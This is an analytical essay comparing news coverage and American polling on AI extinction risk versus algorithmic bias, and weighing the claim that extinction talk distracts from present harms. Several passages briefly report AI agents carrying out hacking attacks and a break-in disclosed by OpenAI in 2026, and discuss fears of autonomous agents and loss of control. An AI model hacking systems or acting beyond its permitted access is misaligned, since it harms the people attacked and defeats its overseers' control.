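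Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos categorized AI risks differently in two 2025 papers on news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* had a separate category for existential risk, which applied to 6.7 percent of the North American articles that reported some harm from AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* used seven broader categories from an existing list of AI risks. It put extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbots that make mistakes and systems that nobody can explain. That category applied to 20.1 percent of the American articles. Quoting the second figure as evidence that the press is preoccupied with extinction would mislead most readers, who wouldn't know that it includes chatbots' mistakes.

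### Before ChatGPT

Chuan and colleagues found that 53 percent of articles mentioned a benefit of AI and 48 percent mentioned a risk. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and loss of privacy. The main topic was business and the economy in 143 articles, "threat" in 34 and "ethics" in 25. Neither of the last two topics matches the extinction story or the bias story exactly. For example, one of the ethics articles was about using AI to combat the wildlife trade. Newspapers gave few specifics when they mentioned a threat to human existence, but they were fairly specific about job losses and misuse.

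Nguyen and Hekman used software to analyse 3,098 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. The software grouped the articles by vocabulary and searched for words associated with four risks. References to biased data, identified by words such as "discrimination", "racism" and "sexism", appeared in 931 articles, or 30 percent. References to surveillance appeared in 756, to cybercrime and cyberwar in 621, and to misinformation in 279. Coverage became more critical over the period, and the number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

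This is good evidence that bias had become a regular subject of AI news before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that bias received more coverage than extinction, because the program didn't search for extinction. Counting words can also overstate the coverage of bias. The program found references to bias in 61 of the 110 articles about AI weapons, perhaps partly because "discrimination" in the law of war means distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

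*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. For the study, people read and coded 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. A quarter of the articles mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality, 9 percent mentioned an unforeseen risk or a "run-away train", and fewer than 5 percent mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

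The most common complaint, made in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well. Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present. Only five were exclusively about the future, and four of those emphasised benefits. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it were usually criticising hype. Coverage in these three newspapers that year did not focus on doomsday.

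### After ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT changed the amount of AI coverage far more than its content. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*, over the six months before and after the launch. Attention to AI rose tenfold, while the share of danger-related language rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent. These figures imply roughly twelve times as many references to danger, mostly because of the growth in AI news. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones and so exaggerate the increase in coverage.

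Alarm was much more prominent in British headlines. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. "Impending danger" was the largest theme, at 37 percent. Headlines that explained AI or announced a new product made up 26 percent, and only 13 percent were about useful things AI could do.

Roe and Perkins's study is the best evidence for the complaint about doomsday coverage, but it is weaker than it looks. Its danger theme includes both a headline reporting Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and one saying that AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk, and Roe and Perkins don't give separate totals for the two kinds of danger. They also had no theme for bias, so their figures can't show which story received more coverage. They stopped collecting on 30 May 2023, the day AI scientists and company heads published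 their one-sentence statement about extinction, so they missed nearly all the coverage of it.

Allaham and colleagues' study of 27 countries covers a longer period. They collected 42,853 articles about AI, and GPT-4o found descriptions of harm in 16,312 of them. These are the shares of those 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of risk:

- Societal risks, such as lost jobs and election misinformation: 50.6 percent
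- Legal and rights-related risks: 32.9 percent, including 13.0 percent for discrimination and bias
- Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI: 14.2 percent
- Unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes: 8.3 percent
- Existential risks: 7.2 percent
- Environmental risks: 1.9 percent

Existential risk appeared in about 3 percent of all 42,853 articles and discrimination in about 5 percent, so neither was a main theme of AI news. The existential risk category was broader than the paperclip story because it included loss of control leading to nuclear war.

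The method is not precise enough to justify the decimals. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's choices with those of human coders on 1,060 descriptions of harm, they found that GPT-4o had put 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. Errors this common could easily reverse the order of existential risk and unsafe content. They are less likely to explain the gap between existential risk and the societal category, which is seven times as large.

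### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Material | Extinction or nearest category | Bias or nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, five US papers, 2009–2018 | "Threat" the main topic of 9% | "Ethics" the main topic of 6% |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles, four outlets, 2010–2021 | No category | Related words in 30% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US papers, 2021–2022 | Under 5% | 25% |
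| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines, January–May 2023 | "Impending danger" 37%, including lost jobs | No category |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting harm, 2022–2024 | 7% | 13% |
| Allaham and colleagues, US articles only | 7,983 articles reporting harm, 2022–2024 | 20%, including ordinary errors | 20%, including hate speech |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing counts of headlines with counts of full articles. Editors write headlines to attract attention, and Roe and Perkins gave each headline one theme. A long article under an alarming headline might also discuss copyright, discrimination and a company's share price, and a coder who reads the whole text can record all of them. Someone who reads only headlines will therefore get a more frightening impression of AI than someone who reads the articles. Because many people mostly read headlines,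 the headline count may be closer to what the public saw, even though it describes what journalists wrote less accurately.

The results also depend on the year studied. Vicsek and colleagues studied a quiet period when reporters were disappointed with AI, while Roe and Perkins studied five months in which the number of headlines grew fivefold.

Coders also differ in whether they separate a newspaper's own view from the views it quotes. The headline about annihilation reported what Musk had said, but it still counted towards "impending danger". Vicsek and colleagues found that extravagant claims about AI's promise usually took up a sentence or two and came from people with a stake in the product. A coder who records every mention will find more drama than one who judges an article as a whole.

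Some articles express fears about AI only through comparisons. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that likening AI to nuclear weapons or climate change was common in all three newspapers it studied. An article can do this without mentioning extinction, and it isn't obvious how to count such an article.

Because of such differences, scholars can cite the same research for nearly opposite complaints. Roe and Perkins cite a 2018 study of British news by J. Scott Brennen as evidence that newspapers dwelt on sensational threats to the world. Vicsek and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of business influence on AI news, which critics say led the coverage to play down the risks. Both complaints could be fair if a few frightening articles stood out among many product announcements. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse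 of Emerging Technologies*, proposes four shared categories to make future studies easier to compare. These would help, although the "evaluation" category would still need to be divided to separate extinction from bias.

### Differences between countries and political camps

In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of the European and Middle Eastern articles that reported harm and 6.7 percent of the North American ones. The share was lowest in Africa. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reviews an earlier comparison, which found that American coverage focused more on business and technological development, while British and Australian coverage concentrated on regulation, security and technology.

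The six-country study found larger differences in coverage of discrimination and toxic content, from 15.5 percent of articles in India to 24 percent in South Africa and 26 percent in Israel. The researchers suggest that the history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain the two high figures. The figures may simply reflect the choices of two newspapers, since the *Daily Maverick* supplied 72 percent of the South African articles and the *Jerusalem Post* 71 percent of the Israeli ones. Both of the team's studies excluded articles in languages other than English, so they are a poor guide to what most Indians or South Africans read.

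Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Australia and its neighbours was 23.1 percent, but there were so few of these articles that it could represent 3 out of 13.

In the United States, right-leaning outlets also wrote the most about discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 36 percent of their articles on harm, compared with 25 percent for left-leaning outlets. The two groups covered different examples. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers were skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff,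 who was eight months pregnant when facial recognition software identified her as a carjacking suspect.

All of these complaints are about algorithmic bias, but the two sets of readers hear about different victims and would probably want different remedies. A total for "discrimination" therefore overstates coverage of the story that ProPublica and Buolamwini told.

Political leaning made little difference to the share of British headlines about "impending danger", which was 32 percent at the *Guardian* and 34 percent at the *Telegraph*. Two right-leaning papers differed much more, with 47 percent at the *Times* and 29 percent at the *Daily Mail*.

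### Who gets quoted

AI news has cited companies far more often than any other kind of source. Chuan and colleagues found business sources in 65 percent of articles, scientists in 29 percent and other experts in 24 percent. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 155 of the 208 articles cited somebody from a company, 35 cited a politician or official and 8 cited an activist.

The tone of articles varied clearly with the sources they cited. When everyone cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent of articles emphasised benefits, compared with 46 percent when reporters added at least one outsider and 12 percent when they cited nobody with a stake. Seven of the eight articles that cited activists emphasised costs. These figures don't prove that the sources set the tone, because a reporter already writing about a harm is more likely to phone an activist. Some reporters also supplied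 the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 percent in the *New York Times* still emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Even among academics, attention went to very few people. Earlier research reviewed in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space in the United States and Britain, and that women made up only 6 percent of the experts. The reporting was also concentrated, with one journalist, Cade Metz, writing nearly 200 of the articles in Nguyen and Hekman's sample.

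This probably put the bias story at a disadvantage, since activists and women had done much to make it known. It still appeared in a quarter of the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied. Reporters told it partly by quoting former employees, such as Timnit Gebru after she lost her job at Google.

The press's habit of quoting company sources affected the extinction story differently over time. Before ChatGPT, those sources mostly talked about benefits, which left little room for talk of doomsday. By May 2023 some company heads were giving warnings themselves, and the *Telegraph* ran a headline about a "chatbot boss" who admitted that AI threatened "significant harm". When executives give such warnings, the press spreads them by quoting the executives. Warnings about biased software rarely spread this way because chief executives rarely make them.

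### The warnings of September 2026

A former insider also helped set off the largest recent wave of news coverage of AI extinction risk. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher who had left a leading AI company, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian retelling of a *New York Times* essay, places the post in a long series of apocalyptic warnings about climate change, Covid and AI.

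The American radio programme *On the Media* covered the subject in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (WNYC Studios, 2026). Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* piece *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage gave readers too few answers. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* collected reactions from the world's press and found that commentators did not dispute that there was a problem, though some suspected business leaders of spreading fear for selfish reasons. A writer in *Der Spiegel* admitted that six months earlier, before the hacking attacks by AI agents, the warnings would probably have looked like an attempt to gain publicity through fear.

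These examples show that extinction warnings had reached prominent outlets in several countries, but because they are all about extinction, they can't show how many other articles that month were about discrimination or jobs. The counts from 2024 and earlier are weak evidence about September 2026, and doomsday may well have dominated AI news that month.

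## What surveys show about worry over extinction and bias

Large numbers of Americans tell pollsters that they worry about extinction from AI, and more say that they worry about bias. How many worry depends heavily on the question, because polls about AI measure four different things:

- *concern*, or how worried people say they are
- *judged likelihood*, or how probable they think the outcome is
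- *salience*, or how AI ranks against other issues
- *support for a remedy*, such as safety standards or a pause in development

One person can give very different answers to different survey questions about AI risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could tell a pollster that it is unlikely, that they are very concerned about it, that they will vote based on the cost of housing, and that AI companies should have to pass safety tests. These answers are consistent, but headlines based on each would give different impressions of how worried people are.

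### Why one poll found 27 percent and another 73

Three American polls from 2026 produced very different results. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In Politico's poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

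| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely: 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How much risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain: 17%; significant: 20%; moderate: 26% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very: 38%; somewhat: 35% |

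The answer options account for most of the 36-point gap between the first two polls, since 26 of those points come from people who told Politico's pollsters that the risk was moderate. A person can think a risk is moderate, or even significant, without thinking the outcome is likely. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone with that estimate could easily be counted in Politico's 63 percent but not in The Argument's 27 percent.

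Politico's total is 37 percent without the "moderate" answers, ten points above The Argument's. Wording could explain this gap too, but so could three months of alarming news or the difference between registered voters and all adults.

Quinnipiac asked about a less extreme outcome than the polling company YouGov did. An AI system "could potentially threaten" human survival without ending it, so people who expect humanity to survive can still say they are concerned. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a survey by YouGov (2026) at the start of April, 45 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Another 18 percent weren't sure, whereas only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding those who weren't sure raises YouGov's figure to about 55 percent, still well below Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

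The five months between these surveys can't explain the whole difference. When YouGov asked its question again in September, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned, according to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates were more worried than liberals, the national figure was below 61 percent, so at least 12 points of the gap with Quinnipiac come from how the pollsters asked and whom they reached.

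Answers to broader questions about AI also changed little around the September warnings. In Quinnipiac's polling, 55 percent of Americans in March and 53 percent in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In a Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. Timing probably explains a few points of the gaps between the three headline figures, and wording explains much more.

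### What a "concerned" answer means

In April 2023, YouGov first asked people how concerned they were that AI could end humanity, and 46 percent said they were concerned. Respondents had just answered a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened them. Soon afterward, YouGov ran a second survey that moved that question to the end, asked about human extinction in general before mentioning AI, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, but 46 percent were again concerned, which is good evidence that the order of the questions hadn't produced the first result.

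The second survey also asked about eight other ways humanity might end, and AI came fifth of the nine. Two thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, two thirds about a world war, 53 percent about a pandemic and 52 percent about climate change. Alien invasion came last, but 25 percent were still at least somewhat concerned about it, so "somewhat concerned" can't indicate much worry.

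While 46 percent were concerned about AI ending humanity, 43 percent were concerned about humanity ending for any reason, even though anyone worried about AI ending humanity should also be worried about humanity ending at all. YouGov explains this as a *conjunction fallacy*, in which a specific event seems more probable than a general one that includes it. The same thing may have happened in 2026. In March, 41 percent of respondents to another YouGov survey were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and in April, 45 percent were concerned that AI would. Both differences are small enough to be chance. But if naming a cause does make extinction easier to worry about, a story about a cause might do so too, even if people remember few of its details.

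### Worry about extinction since 2023

The best evidence of change over time comes from surveys that repeat the same question. YouGov first asked 20,810 adults one such question in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024. YouGov ran another survey in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and compared it with one from June (YouGov, 2025).

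| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |
| September 2026 | Liberals; conservatives | 61%; 44% |

The smaller surveys have a margin of error of about four points, so the change from 43 to 45 percent could be due to chance. The fall to 36 percent and the later recovery are too large to be due to chance. By April 2026 the public was about as worried as it had been three years earlier.

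The extinction warnings didn't produce a lasting increase in public worry. AI scientists and company heads published their one-sentence statement in May 2023, and worry was slightly lower that November and much lower a year later, though it might have fallen further without the statement.

Popular accounts of AI risk may have had more effect on opinion before YouGov's survey series began. The first survey came four months after the release of ChatGPT and shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in some AI development, so the series has no data from before either event. British figures go back further. The share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, according to New Humanist.

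Although the national total has been stable, young adults seem to have become much less worried about extinction and older adults much more worried. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older. Three years later the figures were 43 and 44 percent. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because each age group is a small part of the sample, but YouGov's survey of more than 20,000 people also found that older Americans were less worried than younger ones in 2023.

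In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the liberal figure had risen by 19 points and the conservative figure had fallen by one. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their change alone would add roughly five points to the national figure.

Much of this gap may have opened during the summer of 2026. In April, 52 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of independents were concerned. The difference between Democrats and Republicans was well within the margin of error for groups of that size. The comparison is rough, because party and ideology aren't the same thing.

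In another September poll, by Politico, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent of each group thought this outcome almost certain. The main difference was in the next category, "significant" risk, which 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose.

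The partisan gap was wider when people were asked about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called these risks very serious. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a survey from the same month, concludes that views of AI don't closely follow party. Fear of AI is still much less partisan than many American political opinions, but it was probably more partisan in September 2026 than in the spring.

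### Worry about bias

Pollsters have asked about bias less often, and usually as one item in a long list. A Pew report published in April 2025 found that 55 percent of the general public and the same share of AI experts were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. More people were equally concerned about inaccurate information, at 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts. The groups differed most clearly on job losses, which concerned 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of the experts to the same degree.

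YouGov's April 2026 survey is more useful for comparing the two stories, because YouGov asked the same people about both. 37 percent were very concerned about AI reinforcing "societal biases" and 28 percent were somewhat concerned. For extinction, the figures were 18 and 27 percent. About twice as many people were very concerned about bias as about extinction, so the extinction story hadn't replaced the bias story in people's minds at that point.

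Bias ranked low against other present-day dangers, though, with the smallest share of "very concerned" answers among the 15 possible harms on YouGov's list. Misleading deepfakes had the largest share, at 63 percent, followed by a decline of human oversight in decision-making, at 57 percent. The decline of oversight could worry people who fear either story, since a court that defers to a risk score and a superintelligence that nobody can switch off both involve a loss of human oversight.

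The phrase "reinforcement of societal biases" may be part of the reason. It drew the largest share of "not sure" answers on the list, 19 percent, and people without a college degree were twice as likely as graduates to be unsure. A question about software turning down a qualified job applicant because of her race might have alarmed more people. Half the respondents thought AI was currently worse than professionals at choosing job candidates, and 57 percent thought it was worse at judging court cases. These are two of the uses that made algorithmic bias famous, although people may distrust AI there for reasons other than fairness.

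Differences between groups were smaller than the bias story might lead one to expect:

| Group | Very concerned about bias | Very concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 33% | 16% |
| Women | 41% | 20% |
| White | 37% | 14% |
| Black | 34% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 40% | 27% |
| Democrats | 41% | 21% |
| Independents | 38% | 15% |
| Republicans | 32% | 18% |

Black Americans are the victims in many of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias, but they weren't noticeably more worried about bias than white Americans. They were more likely to be very concerned about extinction, which would affect everyone equally. Seventeen percent said they didn't trust AI at all to make unbiased decisions, compared with 30 percent of white Americans. Only 103 Black respondents answered the question about bias and about 140 answered the other two, so these results need to be replicated before anyone bases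 a theory on them. They are still some evidence against the assumption that the people most exposed to a harm will worry most about it.

The party difference on bias is also modest. A Clearer Thinking survey similarly found that conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, and that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. But Democrats and Republicans who worry about bias may have different victims in mind, as left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets did.

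The share of Americans with little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions shows little sign of a trend. It was 57 percent in June 2025 and 56 percent in April 2026.

### Worry without priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but a quarter of all voters thought so and still left AI off their list. That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, though these figures are approximate because the published numbers are rounded. People who expected AI to end humanity were apparently hardly any more likely than voters in general to treat it as a leading political issue.

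This isn't necessarily irrational. Some of these voters may expect extinction in several centuries, or think that no politician can prevent it. Others may have called it likely without much thought. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares the issue to abortion, where polls gave little indication of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022.

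Many people support regulating AI even though it isn't a prominent issue for them. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

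Support for regulation is a poor measure of belief in either story. In YouGov's April survey, 75 percent of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 45 percent were concerned about extinction, so at least 30 percent wanted regulation without that concern. They could have been worried about deepfakes, their electricity bills or AI's effects on children.

Support for slowing AI development depends on the alternatives offered. Asked to choose between pausing to reduce risks and continuing for AI's benefits, 48 percent of Politico's respondents chose a pause and 31 percent chose to continue. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing down would be good or bad, 55 percent said good and 13 percent said bad, with many undecided. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.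 CBS News found that most Americans also want the United States to develop AI faster than China, which would be difficult to combine with a slowdown unless China slowed down too.

The arguments attached to a proposal may affect public support less than which proposal people are asked about. In its second 2023 survey, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57 percent for the plain version, 61 percent for a version that mentioned the technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent for one that added their critics' objections. These differences are too small to show that either side's argument had any effect.

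### People misusing AI and AI acting alone

Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm. In the CBS News survey, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

This weakens the case that fear of extinction shows the paperclip frame has caught on. In that frame nobody intends any harm, whereas the majority mainly fear people who do. Even among the 33 percent, some may have been imagining a hostile machine from a film, or an agent that makes a terrible mistake, rather than a capable system pursuing a wrong goal. The figure suggests that misalignment is the main worry of no more than a third of the public, though more people may believe in it, because respondents had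 to choose one danger and could have feared both.

The bias frame doesn't match the majority's fear very well either. A hospital that uses a skewed program to allocate care does harm with AI, but unintentionally. Respondents were probably thinking of criminals, terrorists or governments.

Another result suggests that many people imagine extinction without the superintelligence that the paperclip argument depends on. Android Central (2025) reported a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025 in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore have accepted both statements. They may have expected people to use a less capable AI to destroy humanity. They may also have been agreeing with whatever the pollster suggested, since 54 percent told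 YouGov six months later that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so.

### What could explain the rise in 2026

On YouGov's question, national worry recovered from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025 and was only slightly higher by April 2026. The notable changes in 2026 are the rise in worry among liberals and a broader pessimism that had already grown by spring. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent expected more harm than good in March, up 11 points in a year.

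General unease about AI can't easily explain the changes in worry about extinction. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Worry about extinction fell and recovered while Pew's figure hardly changed.

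**Insiders' warnings.** Jacob Coxon's post of 8 September and the statements that followed it reached many people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity meant it, while 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. The warnings are therefore a plausible cause of the liberal increase, but YouGov's April and September polls can't show whether it came after Coxon's post or had already happened by July. The warnings also can't explain the pessimism that Quinnipiac had already found in March, and isolating their effect would take an experiment.

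OpenAI disclosed its agents' hacking over the summer, and an actual break-in might persuade people who would dismiss a prediction. The incident and the warnings came so close together that polls can't separate their effects, and each probably made the other more convincing. If the break-in had been the main cause of public worry, one might expect people to fear autonomous agents most, but Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about human misuse. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether the 33 percent figure was lower before the summer.

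People who use AI a lot are more worried about extinction. In 2023, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points above the national average. Growing use could therefore have increased worry, but only slightly. The share using AI at least weekly rose from 32 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026. If concern among these new users had risen from the lower 2023 rate to the higher one, the national total would have risen by just over one point. But frequent users are also more positive about AI's overall effect. In June 2025, 51 percent of weekly users expected it to benefit society, and 27 percent expected harm.

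Fear of losing jobs to AI has grown. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73 percent in 2025. Pew's figure for the next 20 years rose from 64 to 71 percent in two years (TechSpot, *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects, so job fears may well explain much of the broader pessimism.

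Fears about jobs explain fear of extinction less well. When worry about extinction rose in spring 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry was falling. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern about AI has kept rising and that they fear for jobs. Yet in YouGov's surveys, people under 30 were less worried about extinction in April 2026 than in 2023.

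**Party politics.** President Trump has promoted AI as a national priority and dismissed warnings of extinction, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Liberals may have become more willing to believe in a danger that Trump denies, or more hostile to an industry he supports. Conservatives also heard warnings, including some from Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, but their level of worry did not change. Trump's reassurance may have offset any effect that the warnings and the hacking had on them.

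Partisanship had little to do with the earlier changes. Democrats and Republicans were still close together in April 2026, after national worry had recovered. In May, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov (2026). The most plausible explanation for the increase among liberals is that the warnings and the break-in gave people new reasons to worry, and that party loyalty influenced who accepted those reasons. Testing this would require interviewing the same people before and after September, because separate samples can't show who changed their minds.

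## Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Americans were more concerned about bias than about extinction in April 2026, but their concern about bias might have been higher still if they had heard less about extinction. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to extinction from AI reduces attention to the harms AI does now. Written out, the argument has four premises:

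1. People have only so much attention to give to dangers.
2. Extinction warnings take some of it.
3. Present harms, such as biased software, get less as a result.
4. Somebody gains from this, usually the companies that sell AI.

The first three are claims about cause and effect, which researchers can test. The fourth is about who benefits, and it could be true even if the third is false. A chief executive's warnings of extinction might make a company look more important without making anyone worry less about bias.

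### The argument in 2023

Critics made this charge almost as soon as the warnings became prominent. When technology leaders called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said their open letter was full of hype that "makes it harder to tackle real, occurring AI harms" (reported in Techdirt). In June, soon after AI scientists and company heads published their statement on extinction, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*) and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

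Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who later wrote *The AI Con*, made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. In their account, the distraction works because companies publish alarming but poor-quality research, regulators take it seriously, and the companies then make voluntary promises about imaginary dangers instead of real ones.

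Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* defended the first premise more explicitly. It argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. But it also warned of distraction from dangers outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war. The essay conceded that talk of a rogue superintelligence could draw the public's attention to AI safety, which is nearly the opposite of distraction. These critics explained how distraction might happen but didn't measure whether it had.

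The philosopher Huw Price and a co-author replied to *Nature* within weeks in a draft titled *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Price's later article argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous.

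Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, *Nature*'s editors needed good reason to be almost certain that the extinction argument was wrong, and finding it unconvincing wasn't enough. Price thought they couldn't have had such a reason. One objection is that his principle would forbid nearly anything if somebody imagined a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

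This is a good answer to the claim that extinction isn't worth discussing, but it doesn't show that the discussion takes no time or money away from work on present harms. A hospital may be right to admit everyone with chest pain and still have fewer beds for other patients. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and thinks this is a reason to work on both kinds of risk together.

Much of the disagreement is about how large the danger is. Attention to extinction from AI is wasted if the danger is a fantasy, but a 10 percent chance of it within a decade might justify giving somewhat less attention to biased hiring software. Present harms and future catastrophe have also been harder to separate since the AI agents' hacking in 2026, which was a present harm and also made loss of control easier to believe in.

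In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined a version of the distraction argument in which extinction talk increases investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than extinction talk. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it.

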